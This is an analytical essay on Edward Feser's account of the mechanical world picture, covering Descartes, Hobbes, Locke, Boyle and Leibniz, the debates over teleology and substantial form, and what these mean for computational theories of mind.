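# Edward Feser's history of the mechanical philosophy and computational theories of mind

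## What Feser means by the mechanical world picture

In the seventeenth century, some European philosophers and scientists gave up Aristotle's account of nature, which universities had taught since the Middle Ages, and began to describe the physical world as something like a great machine. The chemist Robert Boyle called the new view "the mechanical philosophy". Edward Feser, an American philosopher at Pasadena City College who writes in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, thinks this change was a mistake that still causes problems for philosophers of mind. He argues that once thinkers such as Descartes, Hobbes and Locke had taken form and purpose out of nature, nobody could explain how a mind fits into the matter that was left.

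Computationalism is the theory that thinking is computation, which the brain carries out the way a computer's hardware runs its software. Feser thinks this theory inherits the difficulty. In *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, Feser (2023) calls it a category mistake to treat the mind as a kind of computer, because human beings are natural things and computers are artefacts. How well that difference supports his argument depends on a set of distinctions from Aristotle, and Feser thinks the mechanical picture mostly consists of denying them.

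Feser has told this history in several works. *Locke* (2007) is a book on the English philosopher John Locke. *The Last Superstition* (2008) is a polemic against the New Atheists, who wrote that decade's popular attacks on religion. It contains his bluntest version of the history, that the founders of modern philosophy made "the single greatest mistake" when they abandoned Aristotelianism, in a sentence singled out by the review *Where has Ed Feser been all my life?* (2009). "From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again", a 2016 paper in the journal *Nova et Vetera*, discusses computation. *Aristotle's Revenge* (2019), a 500-page treatment of the philosophy of nature, introduces the mechanical picture on page 42 and reaches computation some three hundred pages later. *Immortal Souls* (2024) is about human nature. On 17 June 2026, Feser published a blog essay, *What is the mechanical world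 picture?*, on what the word "mechanical" is supposed to mean in this history.

### An acorn and a clock

Aristotle thought that a full explanation of a thing has four parts, traditionally called the four causes. A clock's material cause is what it is made of, brass and steel. Its formal cause is the arrangement of gears that makes it a clock and not a heap of metal. Its efficient cause is what produced it, a clockmaker, and its final cause is what it is for, telling the time. An acorn's material cause is its plant tissue, and its formal cause is the kind of thing it is, an oak at the start of its life. Its efficient cause is the parent tree, and its final cause is the grown oak toward which it develops. In ordinary English, "cause" now means only the efficient cause, so "explanation" is closer to what Aristotle had in mind. Final causality is also called teleology.

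The acorn and the clock differ, though, in the kind of form they have. The acorn has a substantial form, which makes it one thing of its kind, with powers that its parts would not have alone. The clock has only an accidental form, an arrangement that someone has imposed on things that already existed. In *Welcome to the machine*, Feser (2014) applies this distinction to a watch. The true substances in a watch are the bits of metal. They conduct electricity and bend under pressure by their own nature, but they have no tendency of their own to tell the time, and even calling one of them a gear describes it by its place in the arrangement. Feser's test is whether a thing's powers reduce to the powers of its parts. A clock's powers do, once we add the intentions of the people who make and use it, but he holds that an acorn's do not. In *Aristotle watches Blade Runner*, Feser (2015) puts computers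 in the same class as clocks and toaster ovens.

Whether a thing has a substantial or an accidental form does not depend on who or what produced it. Feser says that water made in a laboratory, new breeds of dog and, plausibly, plastic have substantial forms, because they have powers of their own that do not reduce in this way. A pile of stones at the bottom of a hill has an accidental form even though nobody piled them up.

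For Feser, a thing's purpose follows from its form. An acorn has the end of growing into an oak by nature, independently of anyone's interests, so that end is intrinsic. A clock's end of telling the time is imposed by its designer and users. Feser insists in *Aristotle's Revenge* that the acorn has no desires. Nearly all teleology in nature is unconscious, and most of it has no connection with life. The phosphorus in a match head tends toward flame and heat, for example, and copper tends to conduct electricity. Feser borrows the philosopher Paul Hoffman's phrase "stripped-down core notion" for the minimal case, in which a cause points to its characteristic effect and nothing more. Rejecting intrinsic teleology in Feser's sense therefore means rejecting this pointing as well as the idea that nature has plans.

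Someone can also believe in many purposes and still be a mechanist by this standard. In *Intelligent design theory and mechanism*, Feser (2010) calls William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, a mechanist, although Dembski had rejected the label. Dembski compared the making of living things to shipbuilding, in which a designer gives the wood a shape that it has no power to take on by itself. For Feser that comparison is mechanism, because it treats the acorn as a kind of ship. He too believes that God is the ultimate source of the acorn's nature, but he thinks this needs a separate argument and that the acorn's end belongs to the acorn itself.

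### Four readings of "mechanistic"

The 2026 essay takes its material from the Dutch historian of science E. J. Dijksterhuis, whose *The Mechanization of the World Picture* follows the study of nature from the Greeks to Newton's *Principia* of 1687. Dijksterhuis (1950) defines his subject only in the closing pages of the Dutch original, *De mechanisering van het wereldbeeld*, where he considers four readings of the term and keeps one. He warns at the start that its meaning is too vague, and shifted too much over time, for a short definition.

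Taken literally, the mechanistic view is that nature is a machine, usually a clock. Many writers in the period described it this way. Dijksterhuis objects that a machine presupposes an intelligent maker who built it for a purpose, and physics as such was never concerned with the maker or his purpose. The comparison also doesn't fit ancient atomism, one of the sources of the new science, on which everything comes from particles moving at random. He adds that if physicists had really seen nature as a machine, they would have asked what each part was for, but as a rule they asked only what moved it. They did sometimes find principles that seemed to involve purpose, such as Fermat's principle that a ray of light takes the quickest path between two points, but the purposive interpretation of these principles was always their weak point.

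This is less decisive than it sounds. McLaughlin, in *Final Causes and the Clockwork Universe*, points out that a clock, unlike a mill or a loom, does not produce anything; its parts only transmit motion. He concludes that final causes become irrelevant because of the clockwork model, not in spite of it. Feser also notes in passing that all the purposes of machines are imposed on them. So nature could be a clock even if nothing in it, such as an acorn, had an end of its own.

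Another reading ties the word to a style of explanation that looks for hidden parts and how they push and pull on each other. Feser's example is a car engine, in which burning fuel makes small explosions that drive the pistons, which turn the crankshaft. The engine has a purpose, but the explanation doesn't rely on it. Ioannidis and Psillos describe the mechanical philosophy in much the same way in *Mechanisms, Then and Now*, as a commitment to explain the behaviour of visible bodies by the interactions of parts too small to observe. Gravity is the counterexample here, because Newton gave a law for it but never found a mechanism. Huygens and Leibniz rejected his notion of force as unmechanical, but Dijksterhuis observes that later physicists came to regard that notion as the most typical feature of a mechanistic science.

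Machines are also lifeless, and a clock cannot wind itself. On what Feser calls the "anti-animistic" reading, a mechanistic explanation likewise traces whatever a body does to something outside it, whereas Aristotle held that what is natural to a thing comes from a principle within it. Inertia does not fit this reading. A body that keeps moving in a straight line with nothing pushing it looks very much like a body moving from an inner principle, and it was the Aristotelian theory of projectiles that required an outside force to keep a thrown stone going. Some Aristotelians readily accept inertia. Feser (2012) reports an answer on which a law of nature summarizes how a thing behaves given its nature or substantial form, so the stone keeps moving because of what it is.

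Dijksterhuis himself took "mechanistic" to mean "by means of the concepts of mechanics". This is not circular, because by the end of the seventeenth century mechanics had changed from the study of machines into a general theory of how bodies move. He thought that renaming it "kinetics" would have prevented a good deal of confusion. Aristotle's physics was also about motion, but the basic concepts of the new science were themselves mathematical. Medieval scholars, except Nicole Oresme, had used mathematics as a tool and not as the language of physics. Force, for example, was a vague idea when it meant the unknown cause of a change in motion. It gained an exact place in the system when physicists later defined it as the product of mass and acceleration, F = ma. On this reading, the mechanization of the world picture was the beginning of its mathematization, which relativity and quantum mechanics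 continued.

David Hull, a philosopher of science whose dictionary article Feser quotes, objects that many physical phenomena resist explanation by mechanics in this sense, although people still suppose that they have mechanistic explanations of some sort. Dijksterhuis has an answer for modern physics, which he counts as the completion of the same development. His answer helps less with digestion, which nobody explains with a set of equations of motion. Hull deliberately proposes a weaker sense of the term. He says that calling an explanation mechanistic historically meant that it made no reference to final causes or vital forces, and that "in this weak sense" every scientific explanation today is mechanistic.

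Tim Crane, a British philosopher of mind, also uses the phrase "the mechanical world picture". In Feser's summary, Crane's *The Mechanical Mind* includes in this picture both the rejection of final causes and the use of mathematical laws, and contrasts it with an earlier "organic" view of nature. On the organic view, people understood stones and metals by analogy with plants and animals, which seem to act from within toward a natural end. Philosophers later started instead from lifeless matter, without inner principles or ends, and tried to understand living things such as acorns in the same way. Feser treats this as roughly the same as the anti-animistic reading. Crane's version fits inertia rather better, because a stone that coasts for ever in a straight line may be moving from within but is not heading for any natural destination.

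### A definition by what it rejects

Feser thinks that each of these readings is partly right, and he is not surprised that none of them works as a definition. The mechanical picture, he says, was always "more negative than positive", a rejection of Aristotelianism. To explain something mechanistically is to make it intelligible without substantial forms, intrinsic teleology or anything of that kind. The motive was largely practical, because early modern thinkers wanted a simpler approach that would let them predict, control and use natural events.

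In Feser's account, the mechanists adopted the machine as the best available model for a nature they wanted to predict and control. A machine has an accidental form and imposed ends, behaves predictably, and exists to serve somebody's interests. The model also left God a role as the builder, which mattered because the mechanists disliked the Aristotelianism of the universities but were mostly believers. The other themes came with the model. We understand machines through their parts, so mechanists looked for hidden parts in nature. The machines they knew worked by pushing and pulling, and for a time they expected nature to work the same way. Since a machine gets its arrangement and purpose from outside, they also looked for outside influences on natural things. The most impressive machines, especially good clocks, worked with mathematical precision, which made mathematics attractive. Mathematics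 turned out to be the theme that delivered prediction and control, and it stayed, while the rest, including the comparison with machines, gradually dropped away as inessential.

The negative half of this has good support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* describes the mechanism of Descartes, Gassendi and Boyle as largely a reaction to the Aristotelian emphasis on formal and final causes, and not as a single doctrine. Dijksterhuis is closer to Feser than Feser's summary suggests. In his last pages he describes the change as a shift from a "substantial" way of thinking, which asked what things are, to a "functional" one, which asks how their behaviour is interrelated. Giving up the question of what a thing is comes close to giving up substantial form. But the Stanford entry also lists strong positive claims that people came to associate with seventeenth-century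 mechanism, namely that there is one kind of matter and that local motion and contact can explain every change. Shared opposition to Aristotelianism may explain why we group these thinkers together without telling us much about what any one of them believed.

The history of what dropped out of the mechanical picture is also a history of physics. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people have over the centuries tied mechanism to contact action, determinism, mathematics and much else, and the core that appears to remain is explaining a thing by its causes and the organised capacities of its parts. This is a looser form of the hidden-parts reading. Biology, neuroscience and cognitive science, the field to which computationalism belongs, still use it, so Feser is too quick to dismiss it.

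Feser's earlier definition gave the machine a larger role. In a passage from *Aristotle's Revenge* quoted in Johnson's review of the book, the mechanical picture is the view that we should understand a natural object "on the model of a machine or artifact" and "therefore" reject substantial form and intrinsic teleology. This view drops formal and final causes, keeps material and efficient causes with new meanings, and also drops the idea of irreducibly different kinds of natural substance. In 2026 Feser reverses the order, though I would not call this a change of mind. He now says that mechanists first wanted to be rid of Aristotle and took up the machine because it suited that purpose.

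In 2010 Feser already took the core of mechanism to be the rejection of formal and final causes, and held that push-pull causation was later dropped. Monte Johnson, a historian of ancient philosophy, complained at the time that this definition was entirely negative. Feser calls the denial of teleology "arguably the fundamental and non-negotiable component" in the 2019 book.

The order affects who counts as a mechanist. If the machine model defines the picture, a physicist who doesn't think of nature as a clock or engine is not a mechanist. Under the 2026 definition, anyone who does without substantial forms and intrinsic ends is a mechanist, whatever they think of machines. That includes nearly every working scientist, much as Hull's weak sense does. Because this definition excludes intrinsic purpose from the mechanical picture, Feser cannot present that exclusion as a discovery. He has to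 show from the texts that particular philosophers held such a picture, and argue that they were wrong to hold it.

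## What Descartes, Hobbes and Locke removed from nature

### Descartes and the stone

Of the three philosophers, Descartes comes closest to stating the view Feser attributes to the mechanists. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) he wrote that the nature of body consists "simply in its being something which is extended in length, breadth and depth". To show this, he asked what a stone could lose and still be a body. It could lose its hardness, because a melted or powdered stone is still a body. It could lose its colour, since some stones are transparent, and its weight, since fire is very light and people still counted it as a body. It could also lose its heat or cold. All that remains is something extended in space, which geometry can describe.

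Descartes also removed purpose from nature. In the *Meditations* (1641) he called the search for final causes useless in physics, because he could not claim to know God's aims. He also discussed a patient with dropsy, who is thirsty although drinking will do him harm. A badly made clock follows the laws of nature as exactly as a good one, and so does the patient's body, although we say it has gone wrong. Wheeler (2008), in *God's Machines*, quotes Descartes's remark that calling the body's nature disordered is "merely an extraneous label". Wheeler adds that Descartes wavered and sometimes wrote as if God's design set the standard for a healthy body. In both versions the standard comes from outside the body, so in Feser's terms it is imposed.

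First Things' *Eliminative materialism* quotes Feser as saying that Galileo and Descartes left a world of "colorless, odorless, soundless, meaningless, purposeless particles in motion". On this view, as Feser (2021) explains in *Make-believe matter*, the redness and sweetness of an apple exist only in the experience of the person eating it. So does the warmth you feel after a swig of coffee, though it seems to be in your throat. Feser thinks this is also why Descartes took animals to be machines without feeling. On Descartes's view, animals have no reason and therefore no mind, so they can only be extended matter.

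Feser traces the mind-body problem to Descartes's conception of matter. People usually trace it to his immaterial soul, because it is hard to see how such a thing could move a body. Feser quotes William Barrett's *Death of the Soul* (1986), which says that the trouble with dualism "comes from the side of the body". Feser argues that Descartes takes colours and pains, as we experience them, out of matter and puts them in the mind. A later materialist identifies the mind with the brain but keeps Descartes's conception of matter. The brain is made of that matter, so it cannot contain the colours and pains either, and the materialist has no immaterial mind to put them in.

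Feser makes a parallel argument about purpose in *The Last Superstition*. Planning a trip or picturing a friend is directed toward something. If matter has no directedness of any kind, he argues, then reducing the mind to matter is "simply a conceptual impossibility". Ooblick quotes this phrase in a hostile blog post, also titled *The Last Superstition*.

Conciliar Post's *The Corpuscular Cosmos of the Early Modern Philosophers* (2015) quotes Thomas Nagel, an atheist, who also traces the modern mind-body problem to Galileo and Descartes's decision that physics should describe the world in precise mathematical terms. In a text reposted as My Seriously Unserious Life's *hitting metaphysical snooze button* (2009), Feser relies on the historian E. A. Burtt, whom he credits with the theme that the problem is a natural outcome of mechanism.

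The argument depends on the mathematical description of matter being complete. Feser denies that it is, and compares the description to the statistician's "average person", a useful abstraction that doesn't correspond to any actual person. A materialist could agree and still think that the mind is the brain. Some recent philosophers have put colours and feelings back into matter, and concluded that even rocks have something like consciousness. Feser replies that they have kept half of Descartes's mistake, because they still assume that such qualities belong only to minds. So his argument works against materialists who think physics leaves nothing out, but it needs further support against other materialists.

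### The machine that could not hold a conversation

According to Wheeler, Descartes explained digestion, sleep, memory, the appetites and the passions, among other things, as workings of the bodily machine that need no mind. In his account, fluids called animal spirits flow through the nerves and move the muscles. Their flow also alters the brain, so the machine responds differently the next time. Hunger begins as activity in the nerves of the stomach, which is enough by itself to start the body looking for food.

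Descartes did not think a machine could reason. In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagines a machine that speaks, and even cries out when someone touches it in a certain spot. He says it could never arrange its words to give a sensible answer to whatever people said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". He argues that reason is "a universal instrument", while a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each thing it does. He concludes that it is "for all practical purposes impossible" for a machine to have enough parts to cope with every situation in life. Computationalists therefore accept his view of matter but not his view of the mind, although they could also adopt his mechanical account of memory and appetite.

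His reason for thinking this has not held up. As Carchidi notes in *Rescuing Mind from the Machines*, Alan Turing showed that one machine with a fixed structure can carry out any computation that any machine can. Carchidi still thinks that language models fail Descartes's test, because their inputs determine their outputs. But Descartes meant the test for someone who can observe only the machine's behaviour, not how it produces its answers. Language models now give sensible answers to almost anything people say to them, which he thought no machine would ever do. Feser's objection to machine minds does not depend on the test, because it concerns what a machine is, not how well it talks.

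### Hobbes and the adding of names

Thomas Hobbes accepted a world of moving matter but not an immaterial mind. Machamer (2012), in *The Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes*, quotes Hobbes's rule from *De Corpore* (1655) that there is no cause of motion "except in a body contiguous and moved". In *De Corpore*, Hobbes also said that Aristotle's formal and final causes are really efficient causes. A final cause, he wrote, has "no place but in such things as have sense and will". This means an acorn has no end. People do have ends, but for Hobbes these are also motions that cause them to act.

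In a passage quoted in First Things' *Descartes's myth*, Gilbert Ryle says that Descartes could not accept Hobbes's view that human nature differs from clockwork only in its complexity. Hobbes therefore has no separate mind in which to put the colours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes*, he held in 1640 that colours belong to perceivers and not to objects. In *Leviathan* (1651) he says that red is motion both in the object and in us, and he seems happy not to settle where red itself belongs. Feser says a materialist will always find this gap.

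*Leviathan* also contains the sentence for which historians of computing remember him. Reason, Hobbes says in chapter 5, "is nothing but Reckoning (that is, Adding and Substracting)" of the consequences of names. *De Corpore* opens with the same idea and works through an example. Someone sees a thing far off and can tell only that something is there, which gives him the idea we call "body". As he comes nearer he sees it move about by itself, and he adds the idea "animated". Nearer still he hears a voice and sees other signs of a mind, and adds "rational". He then takes all of this to be one thing, and his compound idea is the one we call "man":

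body + animated + rational = man

If the man walks away, the process becomes subtraction. The observer loses sight first of the signs that the man is rational, then of the signs that he is alive, and finally sees only a body. Hobbes extended the idea to language, treating a proposition as the sum of two names and a syllogism as the sum of three.

Hobbes had already raised part of this with Descartes in 1641, in the third set of objections that Descartes published with the *Meditations*. He agreed that "I am thinking" implies that I exist, but he denied that it shows what I am. One might as well argue, he said, "I am walking, therefore I am a walk". An act needs a subject, and Hobbes said we can understand the subject of any act only as something bodily. He also suggested that reasoning might be nothing more than joining names with the word "is". In that case reasoning would depend on names,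 names on the imagination, and the imagination on motions in the organs of the body, and the mind would be nothing but those motions.

Descartes replied that "thought", unlike "a walk", can mean the thing that thinks as well as the act of thinking, and that Hobbes had given no reason why that thing must be a body. He added that when we reason we join the things that names signify, not the names, because people who speak different languages can reason about the same things.

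### Was Hobbes a computationalist?

John Haugeland, a philosopher who wrote an early book on artificial intelligence, credited Hobbes with "prophetically launching Artificial Intelligence". The Stanford entry calls this "rather over-dramatic" and objects mainly that Hobbes never worked the idea out. For example, Hobbes knew that it is a bad argument to say that every man is an animal, some animal is a quadruped, and therefore some man is a quadruped. But this argument adds its names together in the same way as a good one. Adding therefore doesn't explain what makes reasoning valid, and Hobbes did not supply the further rules that would.

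Scholars also disagree about what Hobbes's reasoner adds together. In *Hobbes's Challenge*, Dascal credits Hobbes with the computational theory but points out that his symbols are the words of ordinary language. This shocked his contemporaries because words are conventional, so if we think in words, truth might be a matter of convention too. In *The Money of Fools*, McIntyre (2015) thinks this gives language too large a part. On McIntyre's reading, names get their meaning from images left over from the senses, and animals can think without names. The example of the approaching man supports McIntyre, because Hobbes says the observer would have the same ideas even if nobody had yet named anything.

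McIntyre calls Hobbes a "proto-functionalist" about thinking, because Hobbes characterised thoughts by their causes and effects. McIntyre does not apply the label to his account of sensation, because Hobbes identified the felt quality of an experience with motion in the body. *Passionate thought* (1993) denies that Hobbes was a forerunner of the computational view at all. It argues that, for Hobbes, some thinking does not manipulate language-like symbols, and that intelligent behaviour is part of thinking, not merely its output.

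The sceptics seem to have the stronger case. In the modern theory, a computation works on symbols according to their syntax, so an adding machine responds to the shapes of numerals and needs no idea of what a number is. Hobbes's observer adds conceptions, each of which is already about something. The names can stand in for the conceptions in the sum only because they already have a meaning. Hobbes did hold that reasoning is a bodily process with steps like those of arithmetic, which is a substantial part of computationalism, but he did not suggest that shuffling meaningless marks could amount to thought. Since he takes conceptions to be motions in the body, he still has to explain how a motion can be about a man.

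Feser needs from Hobbes only the idea of matter without forms or ends of its own, which *De Corpore* states plainly. He does not rest his history on the reckoning formula, so he loses little if Hobbes was no computationalist. Neither *Make-believe matter* nor his 2026 essay on the mechanical picture mentions Hobbes. The abstract of his 2016 paper on computation, which appears in Man Without Qualities' *From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again* (2016), attributes the mechanical philosophy to Galileo, Descartes, Boyle and Newton. Crane, not Feser, quoted the passage from *Leviathan*, and remarked in *The Mechanical Mind* that the link between thinking and computing is as old as the mechanical world picture.

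### Locke on almonds, gold and thinking matter

John Locke took detailed notes on Descartes's *Principles* as a student at Oxford. In the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he treats bodies as collections of corpuscles, particles too small to see. If you keep dividing a grain of wheat, every piece still has solidity, size, shape and motion or rest, which Locke calls primary qualities. He calls colours, tastes, sounds and smells secondary qualities, which are "nothing in the objects themselves but powers" to produce sensations in us through the size, shape and motion of the particles.

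Locke argued that warmth and cold are only in the mind, because the same water can feel warm to one hand and cold to the other, although it can't be both. Feser follows Barrett in thinking that George Berkeley turned this argument against Locke. A thing's apparent size and motion also vary with the observer, so by the same reasoning they too would be only in the mind, and no material world would be left. For Feser, Berkeley was "merely drawing out the implications" of what Descartes and Locke had said about nature.

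Locke had a better argument than that. He observed that pounding an almond changes its colour and taste, and argued that a pestle can only rearrange the almond's parts. The colour therefore plausibly depends on how the parts are arranged. Berkeley's reply does not address this argument. But the argument doesn't quite establish Locke's conclusion, because a colour could depend on the particles and still belong to the almond.

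Locke's treatment of kinds matters more for substantial form. He distinguished the real essence of gold, which is the unknown arrangement of its particles, from its nominal essence, which is the idea people attach to the word, that of a yellow, heavy, malleable metal that melts. He argued that we sort things by their nominal essences, which are "the workmanship of the understanding". He accepted that nature makes things alike, but thought people decide which likenesses define a kind. He compared natural kinds to watches, which differ inside and form one species or several depending on the names we have for them.

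In Feser's terms, Locke treats gold as though it had only an accidental form. Its real essence is an arrangement of parts, and we partly draw the boundary around its kind. More generally, the mechanical picture treats things that seem quite different in kind, such as a stone, a tree and a dog, as "different eddies in the same sea of atoms" (Feser 2020).

Locke left matter with few properties, yet he wondered whether it might think. He wrote that we may never know whether God has given "some systems of matter fitly disposed, a power to perceive and think". He saw no more difficulty in that than in God's joining an immaterial soul to a body. Many readers took this as support for materialism, but Locke also argued that matter could never produce thought by itself. The power would have to come from God. For Feser's purposes, it therefore resembles a clock's function of telling time, which matter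 also receives from outside. A computationalist agrees with Locke that suitably arranged matter can think, but holds that the arrangement is enough.

In his 2007 book on Locke, Feser concludes that Locke's philosophy is a "package deal of incompatible elements", as a reviewer quoted on Feser's blog put it. The reviewer also thought that Feser's Scholastic polemics sometimes overshadowed his examination of Locke.

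### What the founders wanted

Feser thinks that practical and political aims, as well as arguments, led these philosophers to their view of matter. Catholic Stand reports that in *Aristotle's Revenge* he says they wanted to turn thought toward "a more practical and this-worldly set of concerns". For the political aim, he relies on Mark Lilla, a historian of ideas, who describes an effort to dismantle the alliance of theology and politics in Christian Europe, for which "the whole of Aristotle would have to be scrapped". Feser also follows Burtt in charging that "wishful thinking" and "uncritical confidence" lay behind the rejection of Scholasticism, and that the moderns made reality fit their method instead of fitting their method to reality.

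There is good evidence that they wanted these things. Francis Bacon, the English statesman who promoted experimental science, hoped that knowledge would improve the human condition. Feser complains in *The Last Superstition* that with Bacon "usefulness would replace wisdom", a line quoted by Ooblick. Descartes hoped that we might become "like masters and possessors of nature". The New Atlantis' *Masters and Possessors of Nature* points out that he was thinking chiefly of medicine and had some hope of escaping the weakness of old age. Hobbes probably provides Feser's best evidence on Scholastic authority. The Stanford entry describes a dialogue in *Behemoth*, his history of the English civil wars, that presents two medieval theologians as writing like "egregious blockheads" and such doctrines as a means of controlling the public and taking their money.

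But Descartes also complained in the *Principles* that substantial forms explain nothing, an objection unrelated to medicine or the Church. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Descartes's Theory of the Mind* reports that the book under review treats his desire for a better kind of explanation as the main motive of his natural philosophy. Hobbes, though he scorned the Scholastics, kept Aristotle's principle that knowing a thing scientifically means knowing it through its causes. Descartes could want better medicine and still be right that "it has the form of an oak" explains very little about how an acorn grows. Feser therefore has to answer this objection, whatever Descartes's other motives were.

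## What historians dispute in the account

Two scholars answer Feser by name. Monte Johnson reviewed *Aristotle's Revenge* in January 2020, and Simon Gaine, a Dominican theologian at Oxford, replied to Feser's 2016 paper on computation. Most of the other relevant work is by historians who don't mention him. They dispute the general story, common long before Feser told it, that the mechanical philosophers removed purpose from nature.

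### Johnson and the missing Aristotle

Johnson's complaint that Feser defines the mechanical picture only by negation has been much weaker since 2026, when Feser made the negation part of his account. But Johnson also says that Feser attributes the picture to nobody in particular, which raises the question of whether the mechanists were a group. Duncan (2003), in *Hobbes*, doubts that the replacement of Aristotelianism by mechanism explains very much, because it is hard to see what the mechanists had in common. Feser can answer that they all opposed Aristotelianism. This is enough for his argument about the mind, which needs only the rejection of forms and ends, but it doesn't explain why these philosophers went on to disagree about so much else.

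In a footnote, Johnson adds that Feser's picture follows the "superannuated account" of Dijksterhuis, whose book is missing from Feser's bibliography. Feser cites the book in his 2026 essay but does not answer the charge that the account is out of date. His other authorities are Hull's dictionary article and Crane's book on the mind, and he cites none of the historians who have since revised that account.

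Johnson's main objection is that the book draws so little on Aristotle. The bibliography lists one work by Aristotle, a 1930 translation of the *Physics*. Feser doesn't discuss the *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle's treatise on scientific knowledge, or mention that Aristotle admired the method of the atomist Democritus. Johnson concludes that Feser is defending a later, Thomistic philosophy under Aristotle's name.

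Two days after the review appeared, Feser (2020), in *Johnson on Aristotle's Revenge*, agreed with most of this and suggested that Johnson had worked to uncover what he openly admitted. The book, he wrote, is "not even about the history of philosophy" but about certain ideas "considered more or less ahistorically". He uses "Aristotelian" as people use "Platonic" or "Marxist", for a tradition and not only for its founder. He had already defended this choice in *A further reply to Glenn Ellmers* (2019), asking what purpose a focus on the tradition supposedly failed to serve. He conceded to Johnson that he should have cited some of the scholarship the review listed.

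Feser and Johnson also disagree about a point of Aristotle's logic. Feser often defends a claim, such as the reality of change, by arguing that anyone who denies it ends up contradicting himself. Johnson points out that Aristotle ranked such indirect proofs below direct ones. Feser's reply seems fair. He says that he reserves indirect arguments for basic, self-evident assumptions, and that Aristotle also thought it showed a lack of education to demand a direct proof of something self-evident, such as the principle of non-contradiction.

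Feser's appeal to ideas "considered more or less ahistorically" is a good defence of his use of the word "Aristotelian", but it does not cover his claims about the mechanists. When he says that the founders of modern philosophy made a great mistake, or that they wanted to predict and control nature, he is describing what particular people did and why, which historians can check.

Johnson also notes that on page 50 Feser admits that the early moderns still applied final causes to human beings, God and the laws of nature. He complains that Feser makes little of this, except to assert that an atheistic version of the mechanical picture is incoherent. Feser calls the summary unjust. He points to his argument that an atheist, unlike Descartes, has no immaterial mind in which to put thought and consciousness. He also argued that the idea of a law of nature was originally theological, and that every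 account of laws without God fails except an Aristotelian one. Feser did, then, argue for his claim, but his arguments concern what follows if final causes survived only in human beings, God and the laws of nature, and historians have found them elsewhere too.

### Gaine and the divine craftsman

Feser (2009) wrote that for Aristotle and Aquinas the world "is not comparable to a machine". In the 2016 paper, he wrote that natural objects are not artefacts and that God's relationship to them therefore "is not that of an artificer". Gaine replies in *God is an Artificer* that Aquinas said the opposite. Aquinas described God as related to creatures "as artificer to artefacts", and called natural things "in a certain way the artefacts of God himself". He was drawing on a long tradition that included the biblical Wisdom of Solomon, in which Wisdom is the artificer of all things, and Augustine,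 who described the Word of God as God's art.

Gaine is not defending William Paley, who argued from the watch to the watchmaker. A human craftsman starts with existing material and can give it only an accidental form. In Aquinas's view, God makes the whole thing from nothing, so he can give it a substantial form and an end of its own. An oak can therefore be God's artefact and still differ from a clock in both respects.

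Feser gave most of an answer in *Aristotle's Revenge*. Nobody designed liana vines if "design" means imposing an accidental form, as Tarzan does when he makes a hammock from them, but God did if it means only that the divine intellect is the ultimate cause of their nature. The immediate source of a vine's ends is still its substantial form, so we can discover those ends by studying vines, without asking what God had in mind. Gaine could accept all of this. He and Feser would still disagree about whether "artificer" is a good analogy for God, and the texts support Gaine on what Aquinas said about that.

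If Gaine is right that Aquinas also compared nature to the products of a craft, that comparison can't be what made the moderns different. The belief that ends come from God can't be what made them different either. According to Barnes (2012), in *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*, Aquinas held both that natures act toward their ends from principles within them and that things without knowledge need direction from outside. So an end can come from God and still belong to the thing. To show that the purposes mechanists saw in nature were imposed, Feser has to show more than that God supplied them.

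### Boyle's engine

Boyle defended final causes in *A Disquisition about the Final Causes of Natural Things* (1688). According to McDonough's *The Heyday of Teleology and Early Modern Philosophy* (2011), Boyle thought Descartes was too cautious in refusing to look for God's purposes. Boyle held that we can modestly hope to know some of them, though not all. He also argued that God could arrange matter so that each part of "this great engine, the world" worked toward its end as reliably as if it understood that end. The historian Margaret Osler concluded in 1996 that the mechanists "reinterpreted" purpose in nature rather than abolishing it. Ends that had belonged to the natures of things became parts of a divine craftsman's plan.

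Feser's answer, that these ends were imposed rather than intrinsic, is close to what McDonough found. According to McDonough, ancient and early medieval philosophers believed that the goodness of a result can help explain why it comes about, and that ends explain things at least as well as efficient causes do. Mechanists such as Boyle still applied the first belief to nature, since they thought birds have wings because God saw that it would be good, but they gave up the second. In their view, a rock has causal powers by its own nature but has an end only because of what God intends for it.

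Boyle says that a natural thing can act for an end that only a more remote, intelligent agent knows and intends. Aquinas could agree, so this statement alone does not show a break with him. But Boyle's God produces the result by arranging bits of matter, which in Feser's terms gives them only an accidental form. Feser treats the denial of teleology as central to the mechanical picture, but in Boyle's case the denial of substantial form matters more.

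McDonough's dates are more awkward for Feser. The idea that things without minds have ends only because minds outside them intend those ends already appears in William of Ockham, some three centuries before Boyle. McDonough also thinks the motives for the wider change were largely theological. If the goodness of a result explains a choice as fully as weights explain the tilt of a scale, then human choices seem determined, and God seems to have had no alternative to creating the best world. Duns Scotus and others responded by treating the will as a power that can choose a lesser good over a greater one. Gassendi, Boyle and Newton later held similar views. Feser could accept an earlier date for the mistake, but his 2026 account, in which the main motive was to predict and control nature, does not fit well with a change that began among medieval theologians, partly to protect freedom.

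### Leibniz's living machines

Leibniz is a harder case because he accepted that efficient causes can in principle explain everything bodies do, as fully as any mechanist did, but also thought that ends explain the same events equally well. He held that the soul of each living thing moves from one state to the next by pursuing what it perceives as good, while its body moves by mechanical laws. God has coordinated the two, so that when the soul desires something, the body is already moving to get it. Leibniz thought that even apparently lifeless matter is full of such creatures, like a pond full of fish.

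He also found purposes in physics. He considered Fermat's principle about the path of light a genuine explanation by purpose, and extended this kind of explanation to bending beams, hanging chains and falling bodies.

Feser might say that Leibniz's God imposed the light ray's purposes. He can't say this so easily about Leibniz's souls, whose appetites are their own. God created them and arranged the harmony, but Aquinas's God also gives the acorn its nature, and Feser does not say that the acorn's end is imposed.

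Feser could better reply that, by his definition, anyone who puts intrinsic ends back into nature is to that extent not a mechanist. McDonough agrees that Leibniz was in an important sense returning to an older view. This reply is consistent, but it complicates the history. Leibniz brought back intrinsic ends while keeping the new physics, so the physics did not force anyone to give up those ends. Feser should welcome this, because he argues in *Aristotle's Revenge* that Aristotelian metaphysics is compatible with modern science. But it also means that rejecting Aristotle's ends was one of several options in the seventeenth century, and Leibniz, one of the period's leading philosophers, did not take it.

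### Descartes on thirst

When Descartes compared the thirsty patient with dropsy to a badly made clock, he was considering only the body without the mind. For the mind and body together, he called the misplaced thirst "a true error of nature".

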